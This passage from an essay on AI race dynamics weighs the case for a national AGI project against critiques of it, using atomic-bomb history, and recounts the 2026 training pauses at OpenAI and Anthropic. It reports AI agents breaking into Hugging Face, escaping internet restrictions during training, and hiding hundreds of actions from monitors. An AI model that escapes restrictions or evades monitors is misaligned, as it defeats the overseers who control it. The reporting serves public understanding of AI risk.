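Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national AGI project in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay series published online in June 2024. In the essay *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the United States would have some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The companies might remain private contractors, like the firms that build the Pentagon's aircraft. Aschenbrenner presented this mainly as a forecast, but he also thought it was the only sane option.

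His reasoning starts with military power. He thinks superintelligence would do the work of billions of scientists and compress decades of weapons research into a few years. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* compares the effect to the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and Iraq at least 20,000. He believes a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find its submarines, swarms of tiny drones could disable its missiles on the ground, and automated factories could build enough interceptors to stop the rest.

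Aschenbrenner doesn't think a private company should hold such a weapon, since a chief executive with sole control of it might be able to overthrow the government. He also doubts a company could protect it from theft. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), RAND found that without the government's help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing a model's parameters. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories.

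Aschenbrenner also worries that competing companies would rush through the most dangerous period, and this is the strongest part of his case. OpenAI and Anthropic are only weeks apart, so neither can delay for long without falling behind, but Chinese developers are about seven months behind them. If the American companies merged, the combined project could use some of those seven months to work on safety, as long as China didn't speed up in response. Aschenbrenner would like a longer lead, because he thinks two years, unlike two months, would leave room to slow down at critical moments.

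In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members voted for. The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

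The commission offered little evidence that China was racing for AGI, and its definition of AGI was muddled. AGI had to be "as good as or better than" people, but it also had to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is much harder. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that the United States should assume China's progress would surprise it. When Axios asked him about losing control of AGI, he acknowledged the risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. His answer took for granted that someone could control AGI.

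### What Washington has set up

A year later, President Trump made the same comparison in an executive order. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the Genesis Mission aims to speed up scientific research. It gives researchers a shared AI platform and trains scientific models on the federal government's scientific data. The Department of Energy wants it to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The plan doesn't require AGI, and the companies racing to build AGI continue to compete.

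The order also set no defined budget, as Scientific American noted, and came while federal agencies were deeply cutting research funding. At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American economic output, which would be about $100 billion a year today. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* points out that this is roughly the yearly investment planned for Stargate, the private data-centre venture. An AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project therefore doesn't need government money, although it might need government protection.

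In October 2026 Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", which is a coordinating committee, not a team building superintelligence. The name follows his order a few days earlier that federal agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed, as Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* explains. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the committee with the Pentagon's Emil Michael and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. It will also review how agencies learn of hacks and other AI incidents.

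Clayton shares the reasoning of those racing to build AGI. "Not being first increases the identified, and unidentified, risks," he said, as quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). But the government still buys AI from several competing companies and runs none of them. It came closest to commandeering one when Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Aschenbrenner's forecast extends to 2028, so it could still come true.

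### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the racers' assumptions and argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. They write about superintelligence because a state might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, without an immediate military advantage. Their argument has two premises:

- **Decisive advantage.** The first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage over all the others. Its capabilities must therefore improve too quickly for rivals to catch up, and it must be able to defeat their nuclear deterrents.
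- **Survival first.** States know this and act rationally, and they care above all about their own survival.

If both are true, a nuclear power that is losing the race expects its deterrent to stop working, and it may decide that attacking the leader's data centres or chip factories is less dangerous than waiting. It could use a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike, hoping the leader wouldn't start a nuclear war in response. American advocates have given China reason to worry. Dario Amodei, for instance, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

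The follower could also steal the leader's work and keep up without a war. Better security would make theft harder but leave the follower with fewer alternatives to an attack. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could escape this problem only if one of three things were true. China might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something that needs so much electricity and so many chips. Or China might think it could win, which would mean the race was too close for the United States to take its time over safety.

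Their answer to the possibility that China doesn't understand the stakes is too quick. A government might race because it expects its rival to recognize the stakes only later, which is roughly how Aschenbrenner saw China in 2024. A head start would then be valuable, and the rival might not notice the threat until it was too late to attack.

The premises also imply that losing control would be more dangerous. A system that can defeat every foreign army can probably defeat the army of the country that built it. And if its abilities grow fast enough to keep every rival from catching up, its developers will have little time to check whether their methods of control still work. Katzke and Futerman claim that a loss of control becomes more likely and more harmful if superintelligence is as powerful as the racers say, but they take no position on how likely it is.

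Winning the race to AGI could end democracy in the United States, even if the goal was to protect democracy and the system's owners controlled it perfectly. The few officials or executives in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup, but an AI system built to obey its operators might not. A rushed, secret project would also give legislators and the public little chance to set limits.

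Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in an assurance game, but their two illustrations differ on how much a state must trust its rival before it holds back. In one, the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10%. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad. The United States therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. In the other illustration, a payoff table, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. (This threshold comes from swapping the payoffs for the two mixed outcomes, which are printed in the wrong order.) In the table, a race is almost as bad as losing one, while the numerical example assumes that the United States would probably win safely. Much of the disagreement with Aschenbrenner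 is over which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the first premise, that winning the race would let a state dominate the losers completely. They also think racing would make nuclear war more likely and leave safety researchers too little time. They think cooperation could secure most of the same benefits at much lower risk.

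Together, the two papers imply that rivals have reason to sabotage the leader if AGI gives a decisive advantage, and that a country can safely come second if it doesn't. But governments don't know which is true. One might think a decisive advantage is likely enough to be worth pursuing, and hope that its rival considers it too unlikely to start a war over.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they call the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that no state would try to dominate the others with AI, because it would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. The rivals could start by spying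 on the project and corrupting its training runs, then attack its power supply or cooling, and finally bomb its data centres.

Hendrycks and his co-authors believe that major powers are already in roughly this position. To make it more stable, they want governments to explain which projects would provoke a response, to build data centres far from cities, and to consider inspections. They oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI because they don't expect China to tolerate one.

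The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one important respect. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack that everyone would see, but to deter a project by sabotage, a state has to recognise from outside when the project is becoming dangerous. Even METR's study from inside Anthropic gave only a wide range for how much the company was speeding up. A foreign spy agency would usually have less information, so it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

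Sabotage might also fail to stop a project for long, because a developer can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy and spread its work over several sites. Missiles would do more lasting damage, but firing them at a nuclear power could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. The threat would be more credible against a country whose whole AGI effort depended on a few huge data centres, which is another drawback of a centralised national project.

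### The racers' replies

Aschenbrenner accepts much of this. He writes that countries will have a big incentive to disable each other's superintelligence clusters, and that a close race might end in a pyrrhic victory. He proposes building a longer lead and guarding it better.

He doesn't expect a treaty to work. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so a country that cheated by building a few more gained very little. If a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, a country could gain far more by cheating with a secret crash programme. He would rather offer China a deal once the United States is clearly going to win. In exchange for China's restraint, the United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs.

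He responds to concerns about the danger to democracy by arguing that courts, elections and the military chain of command have kept the American nuclear arsenal under control, while OpenAI's special governance structure collapsed the first time anyone tested it. He wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders, whereas the Manhattan Project was kept secret even from the vice president.

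This is a fair objection to leaving superintelligence with a company, but it is a weaker reason to trust the state with it. Soldiers and officials have helped restrain presidents because presidents needed their cooperation, and a government with superintelligence might need far fewer of them.

Aschenbrenner's argument against treaties is strong if a secret project could move that fast. But the same speed would make his plan dangerous, because China would have the most reason to attack just as it became clear that China was losing. Aschenbrenner expects China to negotiate at that point, whereas Katzke and Futerman fear it would strike. Both sides cite the atomic bomb, and its history partly supports each of them.

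### The race against Germany

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew which element could sustain one. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Szilard, by then in New York, asked physicists in the United States, Britain and France not to publish further results that might help Germany build a bomb.

The most important unanswered question was whether a splitting uranium atom released enough neutrons to split others. In March 1939 Szilard and Enrico Fermi ran experiments at Columbia University that suggested it did, and they agreed to delay their papers. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published similar results that month. Joliot-Curie declined Szilard's request to stop publishing, and the Columbia physicists then published too. In April the French group estimated that each split atom released 3.5 neutrons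 (the real figure is about 2.5). Two days later the chemist Paul Harteck and a colleague wrote to the German war ministry about a possible new explosive. Szilard had persuaded most of the people whose cooperation he needed, but his plan for secrecy failed because one well-equipped laboratory kept publishing.

American physicists started withholding their results in 1940. This kept the discovery of plutonium out of the journals, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

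The American government was slow to act on the physicists' warnings. Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, but Fermi initially got only $6,000 for his research. British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and the United States began a full-scale effort that December. Aschenbrenner cites this history in Situational Awareness to explain why he expects the government to be slow again.

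Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists believed they were in a desperate race with Germany. They had good reason to fear a German bomb, since Germany had discovered fission, employed Werner Heisenberg and other excellent physicists, and controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. But in early 1942 the German army decided that a bomb was unlikely to affect the war and handed the research back to civilian scientists, who continued on a small scale and worked mainly on a reactor. The Manhattan Project began its huge expansion the same year and employed about 125,000 people at its peak, so the Americans made their greatest effort after Germany had more or less dropped out of the race.

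Allied investigators found documents in Strasbourg in November 1944 that convinced them Germany had no atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at the project's weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had joined only to deter Germany from using one. He left at the end of 1944 after hearing that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Historians know of no other scientist who left the project for that reason.

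Rotblat recalled in 1985 that many of his colleagues had stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others because they worried about their careers. His departure had no visible effect on the schedule. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

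This history supports the critics' warning that a race can start from a mistaken belief about a rival and continue after the belief has changed. It also shows why the warning is hard to follow, since nobody in Washington could be sure in 1942 that Germany wasn't building a bomb, and a wrong guess might have lost the war.

### The American monopoly

Soviet agents learned of the British bomb project in 1941, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs later gave them detailed designs from Los Alamos. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, four years and six weeks after the first American test. The CIA had thought the most likely date was mid-1953. The historian David Holloway estimates that without spying the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did.

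Soviet leaders responded to the threat of the Manhattan Project by stealing its secrets, as Katzke and Futerman's argument predicts. They didn't attack it, but this is weak evidence that China wouldn't attack an American AGI project. The Soviet Union was allied with the United States against Germany until 1945, and it had no practical way to bomb factories in Tennessee or Washington state. China could at least try a cyberattack on an American data centre.

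The Allies sabotaged the German project. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for German reactor experiments. The plant was producing again within months. American aircraft bombed it that November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining heavy water, killing Norwegian civilians. The attacks delayed the German reactor, but Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb a year before the commando raid. The attacks show how hard it is to stop a project for good, even when it relies on one rare material, and how easily a saboteur can misjudge the threat.

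Aschenbrenner uses the years after 1945 as a model for his plan. He says the United States led on nuclear weapons and then used its lead to make other countries accept nonproliferation. But in 1946, when it was the only nuclear power, the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control and eventually give up its bombs, and the Soviet Union refused. The American monopoly didn't stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The Nonproliferation Treaty came only in 1968, after at least five countries had tested nuclear weapons. The two superpowers negotiated it together because neither wanted more competitors.

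That doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's claim about superintelligence. The United States had only about 13 atomic bombs in mid-1947, too few to destroy the Soviet Union's armed forces, whereas he expects superintelligence to disarm an opponent completely. But his plan therefore depends on AI being far more decisive than the bomb was, so the bomb precedent doesn't prove the plan would work.

### How far the comparison goes

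The comparison with the atomic bomb works best for how a race starts and spreads. In both cases, scientists saw the danger before governments did, each side knew too little about the other's progress, and the leader's success showed its followers that the work was worth doing. After August 1945 every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible, much as OpenAI's competitors learned from GPT-3 and ChatGPT what a large language model could do.

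The atomic bomb is a weaker precedent for keeping rivals from catching up. To build a bomb, a country needed enriched uranium or plutonium, which took enormous factories to produce and had few other uses. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* asks what equally difficult step the United States could stop China from repeating, and suggests that AGI may be more like electricity. Armies depend on electricity, but governments have mostly bought it from private suppliers and never needed a Manhattan Project to develop it. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to plutonium, but they are much harder to control because ordinary businesses need them too.

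Theft could also help a follower far more than it did with the atomic bomb. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a design, but the Soviets still had to mine uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium. A spy who copied a model's parameters would have the finished product, and a country with enough chips could run it almost immediately. A national project could therefore lose its whole lead in a single theft, so security would matter more than it did at Los Alamos.

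The physicists also understood their weapon better than AI developers understand their models. During the Manhattan Project, some of them worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Before the first test, they calculated that this was practically impossible. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for a superintelligent system, which, unlike a bomb, could pursue goals of its own.

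Rivals would also know more about a national AGI project than Germany knew about the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project couldn't provoke Germany into trying harder because German leaders didn't know how far it had got, and the news of Hiroshima astonished German physicists. Congress would probably have to debate an AGI project in public, if only to fund it, and China could watch the data centres being built by satellite. An American crash programme would give Beijing a reason to start its own, and the merged American project could then lose some of the seven months that made merging attractive.

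## How rivals responded when OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in 2026

A developer that fears a race can slow down and hope its rivals do the same. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't stop. The signatories included the neural network researcher and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

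The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and no leading developer paused. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical detail and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 yet. Google was training Gemini by May, and Elon Musk was setting up xAI, which released Grok that November. No model overtook GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index during the proposed six months or for about five months afterwards, but only because GPT-4's competitors needed that long to beat it.

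### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers made a similar request in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several companies' chief scientists and co-founders. They asked the American government to support international work on the technical methods and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which quotes that request, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in one country, or everywhere, build models above a given level of capability.

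This request was much milder than the one in 2023. The employees wanted the means to slow down later, but didn't promise to slow down themselves. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz describes the letter as a call to prepare for pacing that might or might not happen. He adds that many people became far more alarmed as details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Critics called the letter virtue signalling, naive about China, or an attempt to get rules written in the industry's favour. They also asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. That last criticism is the hardest to answer, because the signatories included people who could delay a training run. However, the letter was about training runs at every company, and a chief executive can delay only those at their own.

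Company leaders went further in September, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, according to *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* by Martin, a former Treasury official. Martin doubted that they would act on it. He thought the companies saw themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without assurance that the other wouldn't take advantage. Both were also preparing to go public, and AI stocks fell in the days after the essay. President Trump opposed slowing down. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told AI leaders, according to NDTV.

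Yet OpenAI and Anthropic had both already slowed some of their work without any such assurance, and both did so again that autumn.

### What stopped, and for how long

Most of these slowdowns came after AI models in testing or training accessed the internet or other organisations' computers without permission. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

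| Company and dates in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of Claude Mythos | Other releases, such as Opus 4.7 | Mythos was too dangerous for the public | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate |
| OpenAI, two weeks in July and August, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | Weak security in its research systems, and Astra's cyber abilities | "Great cost" and delays to research, with no figure |
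| Anthropic, several weeks in summer | Some reinforcement learning and non-essential training | Public products | Break-ins during outside security tests | About 150 product engineers moved to security and reliability |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | ChatGPT and the service for developers | An agent in training had reached the internet | One abandoned training run, plus up to 11 days |
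| OpenAI, from 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Its other models | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | One cancelled release |
| Anthropic, November to January or later | Initial training of its next model | Releases of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and safety work | Better security and alignment, with no incident behind it | At least six weeks |

Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos was the longest. Amodei wrote on X in October that it had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches, a blog that is sceptical of such claims. Epoch's scores make this plausible. Claude Fable 5 came out nearly seven weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and scored almost the same. If Anthropic already had a model that good in February, the delay let OpenAI release one first. But Mythos may have been weaker in February than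 Fable 5 was in June, and the delay did little harm to Anthropic's sales, as its revenue growth that spring shows.

OpenAI had withheld a model in a similar way in 2019, when Amodei led its research. It delayed the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. After six months, two graduates of Brown University published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. A frontier model now costs far too much for two graduates to copy, so a company can withhold one for longer before somebody else copies it. But a withheld model isn't always secure. An unauthorised group gained access to Mythos in April, on the day Anthropic announced it.

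OpenAI's summer slowdown affected training as well as release. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing work on a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

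OpenAI kept its biggest reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, when it restarted the run under new security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the company was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September. Two days later it launched GPT-6 Astra, which came from its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 chips (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release but did not say by how much.

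Some of OpenAI's new safeguards will keep slowing it down and costing it money. Automated monitors now check its advanced models during training and testing for signs of break-ins, theft or attempts to disable safeguards. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power used to run those models. Its two training pauses add up to at most 25 days, or 7% of a year, so the monitors could slow OpenAI more than the pauses did, depending on how much of its work needs monitoring. A rival that skips such monitoring gains a lasting advantage.

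On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and retested its defences (IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*). It announced the pause on 25 September. ChatGPT and its developer service kept running, so customers noticed nothing, according to the Chinese news site 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October.

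The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts from the incident on 20 September, but OpenAI stopped only one run at first, so the wider pause may have lasted as little as six days. During the pause, teams of OpenAI's own agents tried to break out of their restricted systems and found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before training resumed. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

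During that pause, OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers probably waited only a few weeks longer for an upgrade.

Anthropic's latest slowdown is different because no accident forced it. On 30 November Amodei said the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. It had planned to start in November but will now wait until at least January, or longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers and researchers to safety and security projects and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). It has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and built highly restricted computing clusters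 that should make its models harder to steal.

Amodei also announced an experimental rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research that would make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Safety research is exempt. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and its second successor, Fable 5.2, in November, which works out to a new top model about every 11 weeks. If it keeps that pace, its capability researchers will be unable to use its best model about 18% of the time. They can still use the previous model, so their work should slow by much less.

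### Can outsiders check?

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see the actual one. Anthropic also decides by itself when its safety work is good enough for pretraining to begin. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because the company draws the line between capability research and safety research, and Amodei doesn't say in his essay who will check compliance.

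Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, published on 26 October, where it told investors that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining "for more than a month" to protect the model from theft. It listed the delay as a business risk because safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors. Five weeks later, after the shares had been sold, the same delay made headlines as an example of responsible leadership. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept launching products. It released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 ten days before the company's stock market debut.

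The prospectus also supports Anthropic's account. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face legal action, so Tech Trenches believes Anthropic did postpone something. METR's team inside Anthropic could probably confirm the dates but hasn't published anything about them.

Amodei calls six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch's record of past leads supports him, since a typical model stays in first place for only slightly longer than that. Anthropic may lose less than six weeks of progress, however, because it is using the time to improve its training data and methods, and some of that work may also make the next model more capable.

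Anthropic's share price doesn't clearly show what the delay cost. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But funds that track MSCI's global indexes had to buy the shares that day regardless of the delay.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that really hurts it in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. The last possibility matters for OpenAI too, because a company whose agents keep escaping has to fix its security whether or not it wants a slower race. Its pauses are therefore weak evidence of how much it would give up voluntarily.

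Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of willingness to slow down, because the company faced no such emergency and didn't make the delay conditional on what its rivals did. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had offered in June to slow down only if every competitor did too. Amodei still rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

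### What the others released meanwhile

While one company held back, the others kept launching products, and so did the company itself:

| Slowdown | Rivals' releases in the same period | The slowing company's own releases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Meta's Muse Spark (8 April), xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta (17 April), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro (23 April) | Opus 4.7, then Fable 5 (9 June) |
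| OpenAI, July to 28 August | DeepSeek's V4-Flash (31 July), xAI's Grok 4.6 (12 August) | GPT-6 Astra (3 September), six days after the largest run restarted |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (22 September), Google's Gemini 4 Argon (announced 30 September) | GPT-6.1 Astra withheld |
| Anthropic, from November | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (both November) | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) |

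Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before OpenAI resumed training, although only selected users could try it at first. Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down. Meta had another new model, Muse Spark 1.3, on the market around the same time. Both Muse Spark 1.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, according to the company's notes quoted by Willison.

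Despite OpenAI's August pause, its Astra model still topped Epoch's index. OpenAI hasn't said how good the model would have been, or when it would have come out, without the pause.

Chinese developers showed no sign of slowing. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted 16 new models in September from ten leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. The count includes image and speech generators but leaves out products built on another company's model, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *不聽美企喊放慢？*. NDTV puts American launches that month at 10 to 12 or more, but it includes updates and variants of existing models, so the two figures aren't comparable. Neither count is a good measure of progress at the frontier. Several of the Chinese releases were small, cheap models such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which developers want because AI agents process so much text.

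聯合新聞網 also cites a count of new language models from eight large Chinese companies by BenchLM, a site that compares AI models. BenchLM lists two in the first quarter of 2026, 17 in the second and 20 in the third. Most of the rise came before OpenAI first paused, and the first-quarter figure is so low that BenchLM may have missed some models.

Chinese companies' plans for future models are more telling. On 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, Alibaba said it would develop models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, up from about 2.4 trillion in its August flagship. A DeepSeek engineer who had worked on V4.1 rejected pacing because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable (NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*). Ichiro Sato of Japan's National Institute of Informatics expects China to keep up its pace because it wants to use AI in industry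 and science.

### Whether anyone reacted

Nothing in this record shows a competitor slowing down because OpenAI or Anthropic had. Both companies were holding back training in August, but each was responding to its own security failures. Amodei's essay in September won quick agreement from his rivals. OpenAI paused again eight days later, after its agent had reached the internet, and would have needed to stop that run even without the essay. On the day Anthropic announced its training delay, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other frontier developers to make the same commitment. The statement named no threshold, date or means of enforcement, and did not commit OpenAI to a matching delay.

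There is no good evidence that anyone sped up to take advantage either. Companies plan and train frontier models over months, so Anthropic can't have built Opus 5.5 in the two days after OpenAI's incident, and Google must have been preparing Gemini 4 Argon long before it. Alibaba's plan for much larger models came soon after Amodei's call to slow down, but before OpenAI announced its September pause. Alibaba also rents out computing power, which gives it its own reasons to want bigger models.

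The pauses were in any case too short to test how rivals would react to a long one. When a leader pauses instead of quitting, the sum *L* + *R* needs one more term. Let *P* be the length of the pause, *L* the lead over the nearest rival that keeps going, and *R* the time that the pause adds to that rival's timetable. The pause then delays AGI by

delay = the smaller of *P* and *L* + *R*.

Suppose a company with a seven-week lead pauses all its work for six weeks. If its rival doesn't react, AGI comes six weeks later. If the rival hurries and gains three weeks, the delay is four weeks. If the lead was only two weeks and the rival doesn't react, the delay is two weeks, even if the company waits longer.

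OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level in the first half of 2026, so a pause by either one alone could have delayed AGI only slightly. A joint pause would be much more effective, because *L* would then be their lead over the best company that kept going. If every American developer stopped for six weeks, that company would be Chinese and about seven months behind, so the pause would delay AGI by the full six weeks. The pauses of August 2026 came closest to a joint pause, but they covered only parts of the two companies' work. The companies also decided on them separately, so neither could rely on the other to keep pausing.

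Amodei's November delay may be a better test. Moving the start of pretraining from November to January will affect a model that comes out later in 2027, and competitors have had time to adjust their plans. They could also delay their next training runs, or try to take the lead while Anthropic waits.

They would also need to know promptly when a pause starts and ends, for the reason Fudenberg and Koh give about hidden progress. OpenAI disclosed its two-week summer pause only after it had ended. In the autumn, it resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. A rival that had paused too and waited for the announcement would have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI resumed.

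## Rules meant to bind every competitor

In OpenAI's post of 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman complain that the company paused training in September "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". The post gives the pause's "real competitive cost" as a reason for shared rules. Dario Amodei had already argued for regulating every American frontier company, because a law "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

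A binding rule can change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier, a project gained 1 by rushing against a careful rival and 2 by rushing against one that also rushed. Suppose a regulator fines every project that rushes. A fine between 1 and 2 produces an assurance game, because each project then does best to be careful if its rival is careful. A fine above 2 makes care the best choice whatever the rival does, so neither project has to trust the other. If the regulator catches only half of all violations, the fine must exceed 4 to make care the best choice regardless. The rule must also cover every project that could win by rushing.

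### Why the companies can't simply agree to slow down

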